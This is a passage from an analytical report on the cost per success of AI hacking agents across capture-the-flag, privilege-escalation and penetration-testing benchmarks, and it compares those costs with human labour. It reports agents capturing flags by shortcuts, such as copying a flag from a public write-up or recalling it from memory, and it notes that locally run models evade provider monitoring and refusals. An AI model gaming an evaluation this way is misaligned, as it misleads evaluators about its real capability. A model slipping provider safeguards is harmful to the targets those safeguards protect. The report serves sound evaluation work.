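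Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed an attack that the agent had carried out. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag in its reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, and on Cybench that share was 31.0%. Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed where the agent could read them, and 17 came from memory or outside sources.

In one of these cases, a Cybench web challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target, so it went to the organisers' public code repository and found a write-up containing the flag. In an InterCode-CTF challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, wrote that the challenge was well known, and produced the correct flag anyway.

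The study does not report the dollar cost of each route, but shortcut runs were probably cheaper than genuine solves. They used fewer techniques, and only 42% of them reached the stage of exploiting the target, compared with 89% of genuine solves.

If 31% of the flags on Cybench don't count, the same spending buys 31% fewer successes, and the cost per success rises by about 45%. GPT-5.5's cost would rise from 39 cents to 56 cents. This correction is only illustrative, because Milner and colleagues used a different harness, and an agent that finds no shortcut may still solve the challenge properly at a higher cost.

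Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. It also changed the order of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall (1 would mean an identical order), 0.88 on Cybench, and close to zero on the Hack The Box challenges. A ranking by cost per solved challenge uses the same solve counts, so it could change as well.

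Evaluators have no easy way to filter out the shortcuts. A keyword check on the command that first revealed the flag marked 28.2% of the genuine solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it could not distinguish between them. The same command for extracting text from a program can be part of real analysis in one challenge and reveal the flag by luck in another.

*Beyond Success Rate* tested for memorised answers on BOTS v1 by asking the questions without giving the models any tools or logs. GPT-5.5 got 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 got 50.0%, while Claude Fable 5 got 14.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna 13.1%. If only the points above these scores count, the cost per 1,000 points is about $4.10 for Luna, $4.20 for Fable and $6.40 for Opus, which was the cheapest at $2.98 before this adjustment. GPT-5.5's cost rises from $6.76 to about $21. The adjustment is too harsh, because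 an agent may well find an answer in the logs that it also remembers. But Opus's first place by cost depends on how one treats answers it may have known in advance. The paper reports no such check for Cybench, whose challenges and solutions have been public for years.

### Costs in developers' own reports

AI developers have so far used cost mainly to compare a new model with its predecessor. The costs in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are for CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents try to create a file that triggers a known bug in open-source software. According to Irregular, the card also reports the success rate. Readers can therefore calculate the expected cost per success by dividing the mean cost of all trials by that rate. They could mistake the mean cost of successful trials, which excludes failed trials, for this figure.

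OpenAI's updated card for GPT-5.2 directly reports the cost per success on Irregular's challenges. In Irregular's later comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 did better on both solves and cost per success, so the ranking is the same by either measure.

GPT-5.6 Sol was no cheaper per success than GPT-5.5. Separately, Irregular concluded that Sol's results did not mark a new threshold of capability, because GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe vulnerabilities. FrontierCyber, one of the tests used for Sol, has agents attack current versions of widely used systems. Success rates on this test are low, and Irregular reports the rate for whichever harness did best. Someone who doesn't know the best harness in advance would have to pay for attempts with the others too.

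### Plotting solve rate against cost

A plot with spending per challenge C on the horizontal axis and solve rate R on the vertical axis ranks models by both solve rate and cost per success. The line from the origin to a model's point has a slope of R / C, the number of successes per dollar, so the model with the steepest line has the lowest cost per success. A model is a poor choice if another lies above it and to its left, because the other model solves more challenges for less money. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier.

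Princeton's leaderboard for the Cybench tasks of Zhang and colleagues plots cost against challenges solved. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest cost per solve, at 16 cents, solving 3 of the 40 challenges for $0.48 in total. The next lowest was o3-mini, at 59 cents. Only these two models are on the frontier. Each of the other seven, including o1-preview at $14.74 per solve and GPT-4.5 at $37.98, either cost more than GPT-4o-mini without solving more challenges or cost more than o3-mini and solved fewer.

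GPT-4o-mini has the lowest cost per solve, but o3-mini has the highest solve rate. o3-mini solves seven more challenges than GPT-4o-mini and costs $5.40 more, or 77 cents per additional solve. For anyone who values a solve at more than 77 cents, o3-mini is the better choice, unless repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini would solve the same challenges.

The frontier also shows how little some buyers get for their money. On Vals AI's leaderboard of 5 November 2026, only four of 48 entries are on it:

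| Model | Tests passed | Cost per test | Cost per additional pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.36% | $0.05 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.25% | $0.13 | $9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.98% | $1.34 | $70 |
| Wonder | 80.36% | $3.66 | $97 |

The top-ranked model, Wonder, costs 73 times as much per test as MiMo and has a pass rate five percentage points higher. Neighbouring models in the table differ by only one to three of the benchmark's 116 tasks, so their order is uncertain, and the true cost of an additional pass could be much higher or lower.

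A single point per model still depends on the spending cap. *Beyond Success Rate* therefore plots, for each model, the share of runs that had found the flag by each level of spending. DeepSeek v4 Flash leads Claude Opus 4.8 by about 20 percentage points at $0.80 and by 12 points at the full budget (95% interval 1.7 to 23.1). Raising the cap would probably help Opus more than GPT-5.5, because Opus's success rate was still rising at the cap, while GPT-5.5 had almost nothing left to solve.

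On harder tests, the curves may stay at zero. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) had agents attack complete virtual machines, excluding models that cost over $5 per million input tokens or over $10 per million output tokens. In preliminary tests on the ten main challenges, no agent obtained the final flag. This left no cost per success to calculate, so they scored intermediate steps, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold on the machine. The best of ten models completed 35% of the steps on average. Dividing spending by completed steps would give a ranking of these models, but a cheap first step is no evidence that a model could reach the flag at any price.

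## Small distilled and specially trained models

Most of the models ranked so far are general-purpose ones that anyone can rent by the token. Someone with a lot of one kind of work can instead train a small model to do it. A small model is cheap to run because it needs less computation per token, but someone has to pay for the training before it solves its first challenge.

Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, has 671 billion. Most of the small models that researchers have trained for hacking have between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters.

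### How a small model gains skill

Training can have two stages, the first of which is distillation. A strong model, the teacher, attempts many practice tasks, and the developers keep the runs that succeeded. They train the small model, the student, to predict what the teacher wrote and did at each step of those runs. The student learns which commands to try and how to react to their output, but not how to recover from mistakes the teacher never made.

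The second stage, reinforcement learning, helps with such mistakes. The student attempts new tasks on its own, a program checks each result, and training makes the choices in successful runs more likely. This works only if the student already succeeds some of the time, which is why distillation usually comes first. Hacking exercises suit both stages because a program can easily check flags.

Distillation of reasoning models became popular in early 2025. That January, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. The smaller models were better at mathematics and programming than the models DeepSeek had started from, and much cheaper to run than R1.

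### What Cyber-Zero's costs cover

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied distillation to capture-the-flag challenges. Organisers often shut down the vulnerable systems after a contest, so the group worked from contestants' 6,188 public write-ups of their solutions. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and another imitated the computer. The group trained several small models on 9,464 of the resulting runs, then tested them on 323 challenges from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, allowing one run of at most 40 turns per challenge.

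Training raised the share of challenges that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved from 22.0% to 33.4%, compared with 43.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper gives a cost of $0.59 for the trained Qwen3-32B and $44.44 for Claude, at the lowest prices on OpenRouter.

These amounts cover only the runs that captured the flag. The paper's text describes them as averages, but they are probably totals for all solved challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can take at most 200,000 tokens of input per turn, so 40 turns would use no more than 8 million input tokens, or $24 at its list price of $3 per million. An average of $44.44 per run is hardly possible. If the figure is a total, Claude's solved runs cost an average of 32 cents each, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost in earlier tests with the EnIGMA harness. The table treats all the costs as totals.

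| Model | Challenges solved (of 323) | Cost of all solved runs | Mean cost of solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 71 | $0.23 | 0.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 75 | $0.12 | 0.2 cents |
| DeepSeek-V3, the teacher | 98 | $2.81 | 2.9 cents |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 108 | $0.59 | 0.5 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 108 | $3.09 | 2.9 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 120 | $22.16 | 18 cents |
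| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | $44.44 | 32 cents |

A solved run costs about 58 times as much with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with the trained Qwen3-32B. Counting failed runs would narrow this gap, because Qwen3-32B failed more challenges (215) than Claude (183). If a failed run costs the same multiple of a solved one for both models, Claude's expected cost per success is between 38 and 58 times Qwen3-32B's, whatever that multiple is. The gap between the trained Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved the same number of challenges, is only about fivefold.

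The student solved ten more challenges than its teacher, which may be luck because each model had only one run per challenge. Another possible reason is that the teacher had help when it produced the training runs. The copy simulating the computer had the write-up and gave hints when the copy playing the contestant got stuck. The group also discarded runs that ended without the correct flag.

Training raised the mean cost of Qwen3-32B's solved runs, perhaps because the model now completes longer challenges. But it probably made failed runs less wasteful. The share of runs in which the model repeated the same action three times in a row fell from 17.4% to 7.4%.

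### PrivEsc-LLM

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) used both stages of training and included failed runs in the cost. The task is Linux privilege escalation, in which an attacker with an ordinary account on a machine tries to become root, the user with full control. The agent proves it has succeeded by reading a random secret from a file that only root can open, so the secret works like a flag.

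The group, at TU Wien in Vienna, started with Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it on practice machines that a program generated with different names, passwords and file locations. The group then tested the model on 12 separate scenarios, with ten runs each, and kept the scenarios' specific passwords and files out of the training data. A run succeeded if the agent became root within 20 rounds, where a round is one response from the model plus the commands it contains.

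| Model | Solve rate (share of runs) | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 40.8% | $0.00414 |
| Qwen3 4B, after distillation | 79.2% | $0.00269 |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B, after reinforcement learning | 93.3% | $0.00213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | $0.0285 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | about $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 99.2% | $0.00469 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.1759 |

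Claude costs about 83 times as much per success as PrivEsc-LLM. Training raised the cost per run slightly, from 0.17 to 0.20 cents, but more than doubled the solve rate, so the cost per success fell by half.

The 20-round limit favours agents that work quickly. PrivEsc-LLM succeeded within five rounds in 78.3% of its runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose to 92.5% when it had 60 rounds. The group later repeated the test with three versions of the instructions and 240 runs for each. PrivEsc-LLM's solve rate stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%, while the untrained model's ranged from 21.7% to 42.1%, so the untrained model's cost per success depends heavily on the quality of the instructions.

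All eight of PrivEsc-LLM's failures came from the one scenario that involves Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. The group deliberately left this kind of weakness out of the training. Of the other 11 scenarios, ten involve kinds of weakness that also occurred in training, and the untrained model could already solve the eleventh every time. On the Docker scenario, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in two of ten runs within 20 rounds and three within 60. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which had no special training, succeeded in all ten.

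PrivEsc-LLM's 93.3% success rate is an average of 100% on 11 scenarios and 20% on the Docker one. If half the scenarios had been as unfamiliar as the Docker one and the model had succeeded in 20% of those runs, its overall rate would have been 60%. Nobody knows whether 20% is typical for unfamiliar scenarios, because the group withheld only one kind of weakness.

A low solve rate can still be affordable at these prices. PrivEsc-LLM's 120 runs cost about 24 cents in total, so each of its two Docker successes cost at most about 12 cents, less than Claude's average of 17.6 cents.

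### When training pays for itself

If training costs F and lowers the expected cost per success from v₁ to v₂, it pays for itself after

N = F / (v₁ − v₂)

successes. Normann and colleagues put F at $121.08, which pays for about 53 hours on a rented H100, a data-centre chip. PrivEsc-LLM saves about 17.4 cents per success compared with Claude, so N is about 700. The table applies the same formula to the other models in the test.

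| What the buyer would otherwise use | Saving per success | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4 cents | about 700 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.6 cents | about 4,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 cent | about 12,600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.26 cents | about 47,000 |

The figure of 700 applies only to a buyer who would otherwise pay for Claude. DeepSeek V4 Flash is nearly as reliable and far cheaper, so most buyers would compare PrivEsc-LLM with that. Some buyers can't send data about their machines to an outside company, and Flash is too large for the consumer graphics card in the study. Its parameters take up about 160 GB, five times the card's memory. Their realistic alternative is Gemma, which fits on the card.

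This comparison may also overstate Claude's cost, because the group used the listed prices for input and output, which may not include the discount for cached text. If they don't, and the discount would halve Claude's bill, Claude would cost 41 times as much per success as PrivEsc-LLM, and training would pay for itself after about 1,400 successes.

The $121.08 covers only the one run of each training stage that led to the final model. To find that model, the group tried six kinds of training data in the first stage and four reward schemes in the second, each for 1,000 steps, although the chosen version came from step 300. If every step took equally long, these experiments would cost about $1,500, and the break-even against Claude would be about 8,600 successes. The search for good settings, the testing and the researchers' time would add to that. Normann and colleagues also leave out the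 cost of the teacher's 2,200 successful runs, but this was probably small, roughly $10 at the teacher's benchmark price of about half a cent per success.

The group has published its code, data and models, so someone who downloads PrivEsc-LLM and uses it on the same kind of task can avoid nearly all of these costs. F is then close to zero for that user.

Falling prices delay the break-even for someone who pays for training. At 100 successes a month and constant prices, the savings over using Claude cover the $121.08 training cost in seven months. If the cost of Claude's level of performance falls fivefold per year, recovering it takes about two years. If that cost falls tenfold per year, the savings never add up to $121.08.

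### Keeping the hardware busy

The cost of $0.00213 per success assumes that the user owns a $1,999 graphics card in a $700 computer, keeps both for three years, and uses them half the time. Including electricity, the machine costs about 35 cents per hour of use. At the measured speed, with 16 requests running at once, a success takes about 22 seconds of machine time.

In three years of half-time use, the machine would produce about two million successes. Few organisations need to test that many Linux machines, so it would need other work for most of that time. If the machine did nothing except 10,000 successful escalations, the purchase price alone would come to 27 cents per success, which is more than Claude costs. A buyer who needs the machine only for this task would need about 16,000 successes to recover the $2,820 cost of hardware and training through savings over Claude.

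Renting a GPU avoids this problem. At the H100 price that the group paid for training, 22 seconds cost 1.4 cents, and the H100 may be faster than the consumer card. The savings over Claude would then cover the cost of training after about 750 successes, if the user has enough work to run many tasks at once during the rented hours.

### From one narrow task to many

PrivEsc-LLM is cheap partly because its job is narrow. Skills from one kind of computer work do not necessarily carry over to another. Zhuo and colleagues also tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of models other researchers had trained to fix software bugs. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none of the 323 hacking challenges. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7%, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%.

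Variety in the training tasks seems to help. When Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on only a tenth of their challenges, it solved 58.2% of InterCode-CTF, slightly less than the 60.4% it had solved without training. When they trained it on all the challenges, it solved 73.6%. On the professional-level tasks of Cybench, even their best model solved only 20%.

Each new kind of weakness needs its own practice tasks, and these can cost more than the computing. Reinforcement learning also needs a working target that can be reset after each attempt and a program that detects success. TU Wien's ten generators of practice machines probably took researchers' time worth far more than $121. A company that spent $10,000 of staff time on such tasks would need about 57,000 successes to recover that sum through savings compared with using Claude.

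Zhuo and colleagues had a model imitate the targets instead of using working ones, so the commands were never tested on a real computer. They suggest that these unverified runs may not teach the more sophisticated reasoning that hard challenges require.

*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, September 2026) describes a much larger effort by a team of seven. The team says that working environments, reliable training runs and access to strong teachers limit such projects more than model size does, and that running the teacher and filtering its output can cost more than training the student. They built about 92,000 security environments from public records of software flaws, contest-style challenges and the history of the Linux kernel, and another 1,377 for hardware and firmware. Even at an assumed 10 cents each, the 92,000 environments would cost $9,200, or 76 times PrivEsc-LLM's reported training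 bill.

The team trained three Qwen models with between 27 billion and 122 billion parameters on 164,269 runs, using distillation but no reinforcement learning. It reports that the models improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can trigger known software bugs, and 10.49% on capture-the-flag challenges. One of the models solved 63.24% of CyberGym and ranked tenth on the public leaderboard on 1 September 2026. These are the team's own figures. Some of its savings came from getting around providers' restrictions, so a company that follows the rules would probably pay more.

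Broad coverage can be split across several small add-ons to one model. PrivEsc-LLM's training changed only one such add-on to Qwen3 4B, and Normann and colleagues point out that a single copy of the base model can serve many of them. This saves memory and keeps new training from damaging old skills. Each add-on still needs its own practice tasks and enough use to justify the cost of creating them.

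### Routing between cheap and strong models

A small model does not have to solve everything if a stronger one can take over when it fails. Suppose a run of the cheap model costs c and succeeds with probability r, and the strong model has an expected cost per success of vₛ. If the strong model eventually solves whatever the cheap one could not, the average cost of a solve is

c + (1 − r) × vₛ

This is lower than vₛ whenever r exceeds c / vₛ. With PrivEsc-LLM first and Claude Opus 4.7 as the fallback, the average is about 1.4 cents per success, compared with 17.6 cents for Claude alone, and the pair still solves every task. Trying PrivEsc-LLM first would save money even if it succeeded only once in 80 attempts.

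The calculation assumes that the leftover tasks cost the strong model no more than average, although they are probably harder. Someone also has to know when the cheap model has failed, which is obvious in a capture-the-flag contest because the flag is missing. The winners at BSidesSF similarly used a small model on the easiest challenges.

Alias Robotics, which sells AI security software, has a system that mostly uses a cheap model called alias1. When measures of alias1's uncertainty cross a threshold during a run, the system switches to Claude Opus 4.5 for a few calls. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) claim in *Cybersecurity AI* that this lowers the cost of a billion tokens from $5,940 with Claude alone to $119.

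This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it depends on treating alias1 as free because the company's subscribers get unlimited tokens. The $119 covers only the 2% of calls that Claude handles, at 2% of the $5,940 price. If alias1 cost 50 cents per million tokens, the total would be about $610, a saving of 90% instead of 98%.

The starting figure also looks too high. At the prices and token counts that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list, a billion tokens would cost about $5,180 with Claude. A discount for cached text would make that much lower, though switching between models would reduce the discount. The comparison is also per token, so it would overstate the saving per solved challenge if the mixed system needed more tokens per solve.

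The company's specialised models have improved. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) report that, counting the best of three attempts, alias0 solved 6 of 33 Cybench challenges in May 2025, alias1 solved 14 in October, and alias2 solved 25 in January 2026. A smaller version, alias2-mini, solved 16 in March. Using alias2-mini first and alias2 for the challenges left unsolved might save money, but estimating how much would require the cost per run of each model.

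### Running a model locally

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware doesn't pay per token. Once they have the machine, each additional run costs only the electricity, which for PrivEsc-LLM comes to about a tenth of a cent per success. A dollar cap then means little, and the practical limit is how many runs fit into the available time. At the measured speed, one graphics card could produce about 1,300 successes in eight hours.

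A model run locally also has no provider that can refuse a request, close an account or notice a series of attacks. Defenders gain privacy, because passwords and details of their systems stay on their own machines. Attackers avoid both detection by a provider and the refusals that kept GPT-5.6 Sol from solving most of Cybench. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers can still refuse requests and keep records.

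This independence comes with weaker performance. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models perform about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The estimate is based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are much cheaper to run than the closed models they match, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

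A few months can make a large difference in what a model can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the newest leading models. This is consistent with open models lagging closed ones by four to seven months, because that lag is measured against older closed models.

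The lag also applies to the best open-weight models of any size. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which came second to GPT-5.5 in the Cybench comparison and refused nothing, is too large for a consumer graphics card. To run a model that size without a provider, an attacker needs several data-centre chips and has to keep them busy to get close to the hosted price. Small models such as PrivEsc-LLM need only one consumer card, but so far they have matched the leading models only on tasks similar to those they were trained on.

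## Comparison with the cost of human professionals

PrivEsc-LLM gains full control of a practice machine for about a fifth of a cent, and GPT-5.5 solves a Cybench challenge for 39 cents. Some evaluators compare such figures with the cost of hiring a human professional for the same work. Published estimates of the saving range from 2.8-fold to 156-fold, and much of that variation comes from how evaluators price human labor.

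A human baseline has the same form as the expected cost per success of an AI agent. If an attempt takes t hours, an hour costs w, and the attempt succeeds with probability q, the cost per success is

t × w / q

A professional who spends two hours per attempt at $60 an hour and succeeds three times out of four costs $160 per success. Few studies measure all three of time per attempt, hourly rate and success rate. Erol and colleagues, for instance, assumed that their human expert's success rate was practically 100%.

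### Which hours to count

Contest records are a convenient source of human times, but they often show elapsed time, from the release of a challenge to the first correct flag. If a challenge comes out on Friday evening and someone solves it in half an hour on Saturday morning, the recorded time may be 14 hours. Elapsed time can also understate the work, since four people who solve a challenge together in one hour use four hours of paid time.

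The human baseline depends just as much on whose time is counted. Suppose ten professionals attempt the same challenge. Three solve it, after one, two and three hours, and the other seven give up after four hours each. At $62 an hour, the baseline is $62 using the fastest solver's time and $124 using the average solver's time. Counting all ten professionals' time gives 34 hours for three solves, or 11.3 hours per solve, which raises the baseline to about $700.

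An evaluator who counts an agent's failed runs should also count human failures, which in this example means using the $700 figure. Using the fastest solver's time instead tests whether the agent can beat the best person available. Nobody can hire that person at an ordinary wage, because nobody knows in advance who will be fastest.

### What an hour costs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives a median wage of $129,180 a year, or $62.11 an hour, as of May 2025. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $75,090 (about $36 an hour for full-time work) and the highest-paid tenth more than $199,850 (about $96 an hour). The occupation's typical duties include installing firewalls, monitoring networks and planning for disasters, so the median is only a rough guide to the pay of people who break into systems.

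Employers also pay for benefits such as leave and insurance. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), wages made up 70.0% of what private employers spent on their workers in June 2026. If that share holds for security analysts, an hour at the median wage costs the employer about $89. The share is an average over all occupations and may differ for well-paid ones.

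A security firm normally charges more for a test than the cost of employing the people who do it, because its price also covers idle hours, equipment and profit. A company that could give the job to its own staff should use the full employment cost as its comparison, and one that would otherwise hire a firm should use the firm's price. For an attacker, the relevant figure is what they could earn doing something else, which may be far below an American salary.

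### Estimates from 2024

Two early comparisons relied on researchers' guesses about human time. In one of them, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 cost $4.19 per run and succeeded in 42.7% of runs, or $9.81 per hacked website. After performing several of the hacks themselves, they estimated that an analyst would need 20 minutes to check a site for one vulnerability. Five attempts at $50 an hour, based on a $100,000 salary, would cost about $80, eight times as much as GPT-4.

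Two months later, the group made a similar estimate in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), which tested attacks on software flaws that were already public. A run cost $3.52, almost all of it for the 347,000 tokens that GPT-4 read. The agent succeeded in 40% of runs, so each working exploit cost $8.80 on average. The group estimated the human cost at $25, or half an hour at $50 an hour, which made the agent 2.8 times cheaper.

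GPT-4's cost per success was nearly the same in both papers. The ratio fell from about 8 to 2.8 because the estimated human cost fell from $80 to $25. The tasks were different, so the lower estimate may be justified, but no one timed a human on either set.

The $25 figure is also correct only if the expert always succeeds. An expert who succeeded half the time would cost $50 per solved challenge. Using the current median wage instead of $50 an hour raises the ratio from 2.8 to 3.5, and using the full employment cost raises it to about 5. The group described its figures for human labour as estimates meant only to show trends.

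### CAI's 156-fold saving

The largest published saving comes from *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source harness of the same name from Alias Robotics. The researchers tested the harness on 54 exercises, many of them from Hack The Box, and allowed up to 100 interactions with the model on each. For each exercise, they compared the best-performing combination of model and agent design with the best human time. They priced human time at €45 ($48.54) an hour and added up the costs in each category.

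| Category | CAI's cost | Human cost | Human cost ÷ CAI's cost | Human time ÷ CAI's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | $0.83 | $5,642 | 6,797 | 774 |
| Forensics | $1.78 | $5,461 | 3,067 | 938 |
| Robotics | $6.60 | $4,074 | 617 | 741 |
| Web | $1.78 | $421 | 236 | 56 |
| Miscellaneous | $3.04 | $516 | 169 | 23 |
| Cryptography | $2.03 | $60 | 29 | 0.47 |
| Exploitation ("pwn") | $93 | $1,042 | 11 | 0.77 |
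| All | $109 | $17,218 | 156 | 11 |

The hourly rate is well below the American median, but the number of hours is a problem. According to the paper, the best humans needed 237 hours for the 17 "very easy" exercises and 9.6 hours for the four "hard" ones, an average of almost 14 hours for a very easy exercise and 2.4 hours for a hard one.

Three very easy Hack The Box challenges account for most of this. The paper lists human times of 116 hours for SpookyPass, which CAI solved in 19 seconds, and about 55 hours each for Alien Cradle and Extraterrestrial Persistence. For Hack The Box, the human time is "First Blood", the time of the first person or team to solve a challenge. The paper doesn't explain when timing starts.

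These three times are almost certainly elapsed time. The best human in the world would not work for five days on a beginner challenge. The times for Alien Cradle and Extraterrestrial Persistence also differ by only one minute, which would be a strange coincidence if they measured work. The small gap would be easy to explain if both challenges were released together and one person solved them one after the other two days later.

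The three challenges make up 227 of the 355 human hours in the comparison, or 64%. Without them, the overall ratio falls from 156 to about 57. In reverse engineering, removing SpookyPass alone leaves 21 minutes of human time, worth about $17, and lowers the ratio from 6,797 to roughly 20.

The robotics time is also doubtful. It is exactly 84 hours, or three and a half days, which looks more like a rough estimate than a measurement. Excluding robotics as well leaves 44 human hours and a ratio of about 21. Those 44 hours still include six for another very easy challenge.

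The 11 complete machines on Hack The Box are a better test because many strong players race to be first. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also consider these machines a more realistic benchmark than the single challenges. Humans were faster on ten of the 11, and their combined time was about 16 hours, compared with 27 hours for CAI. The time totals imply that nearly all of these machines belong to the exploitation category, where CAI's cost advantage is 11-fold.

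CAI's $109 cost is probably an underestimate. It covers only the tokens used by the best combination on each exercise, not the trials needed to find that combination. It also excludes the time people spent giving the agent feedback on some exercises. CAI ran for 31 hours in total, so if a researcher at $48.54 an hour had supervised five runs at once, that would add about $300, nearly quadrupling CAI's cost. The 44 human hours above would then cost about five times as much as CAI.

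Most of the authors work at Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in a high ratio. The paper lists many of the individual human times, so readers can check the claim. An 11-fold to 21-fold advantage in token costs is still large, but much smaller than 156-fold.

### Why a bounty is not a labour cost

Software companies often pay a bounty to outsiders who report a security flaw. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compares these bounties with the expected cost per success of AI agents. The two companies built ten web challenges modelled on real security flaws and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models solved the same nine.

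| Weakness | Agent's cost per success | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed interface documentation at an airline | Under $1 | $3,000 |
| Open folder at a domain registrar | $1–$10 | $5,000 |
| Malicious script stored on a logistics site | Under $1 | $18,000 |
| Takeover of a financial firm's cloud storage | Under $1 | $2,000 |
| Server tricked into contacting an internal cloud service | $1–$10 | $27,500 |
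| Passwords or keys in public code repositories | Not solved | $12,000 |
| Memory contents exposed by a bank's server | Under $1 | $4,800 |
| Faulty session logic at a router company | $1–$10 | $20,000 |

The agents also solved two challenges for which the companies list no bounty, each for under $1.

One success on each of the seven solved challenges with a bounty would cost at most $34 in total, while the bounties add up to $80,300, at least 2,300 times as much. This ratio does not measure savings on labour, because companies set bounties mainly by how much damage a flaw could do. The stored script earned $18,000 and the storage takeover $2,000, but this does not show that the script took nine times as much work. The agents needed less than a dollar for either.

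A bounty also has to pay for searches that find nothing. Suppose a bounty hunter examines 50 websites for four hours each and finds one flaw worth $18,000. The hunter earns $90 per hour, although exploiting the flaw may have taken only 20 minutes once the hunter had found the right page. The agents in the main test didn't have to search like this because each one started at a site known to have a flaw. When they had to look for flaws across the whole domain, the cost per success at least doubled.

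Bounty programmes pay nothing for many valid reports. In a one-week exercise with CAI, people without a professional background in bug hunting submitted six reports to bounty programmes, which classed two as duplicates of earlier reports, classed one as informative and rejected another. Three professional bug hunters using CAI submitted four reports. One was out of scope, and the other three were still awaiting review when the paper came out.

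An experienced penetration tester (someone organisations pay to break into their systems) solved the Wiz challenges before the agents did, to make sure the challenges were fair. The tester's time would be a proper baseline, but Wiz Research and Irregular don't report it. If each of the seven challenges had taken an hour at the median wage, the tester would have cost $435, at least 13 times as much as the agents. The tester would also have solved the challenge with the secrets in public repositories, which no agent solved.

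### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports the most realistic comparison so far. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They checked every submission with the university's IT staff.

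The group's own harness, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that hands tasks to any number of sub-agents, and a separate module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The abstract reports nine valid findings, 82% valid submissions, second place overall, and a cost of $18 an hour for certain versions, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. The nine findings and the $18 rate come from two different versions of ARTEMIS.

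| Version | Cost per hour | Valid submissions | Ten hours at that rate | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (GPT-5) | $18.21 | 6 of 11 (55%) | $182 | $30 |
| A2 (several models) | $59.00 | 9 of 11 (82%) | $590 | $66 |

The version that came second beat nine of the ten professionals but cost as much per hour as a human. The cheaper version beat five of the ten.

An hourly rate doesn't depend on how much a worker finds. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, stopped after less than 20 minutes with four valid findings, so its hourly cost would be a poor guide to its cost per finding. Lin and colleagues also convert A1's hourly rate to $37,876 for a year of 40-hour weeks, compared with an average salary of $125,034 for a penetration tester. But if an agent spent a year on one network, its cost per finding would rise as it ran out of new vulnerabilities.

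The last two columns of the table are approximate because they assume that spending was even over time. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten. Dividing the full 16-hour cost by the number of scored findings gives upper limits of $49 per finding for A1 and $105 for A2. A2 made three more valid findings than A1, at an extra cost of about $136 each, though five of its nine findings were critical, compared with two of A1's six.

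The human cost per finding depends on which professionals are counted and what they earn. The ten professionals made 69 valid submissions, an average of 6.9 each, and the two most productive made 13 each. The table shows the cost of ten hours of work, calculated in three ways.

| Price of ten hours | Average professional, per valid finding | Most productive two, per valid finding |
|---|---|---|
| $621 (median wage) | $90 | $48 |
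| $887 (full employment cost) | $129 | $68 |
| $2,000 (the study's fee) | $290 | $154 |

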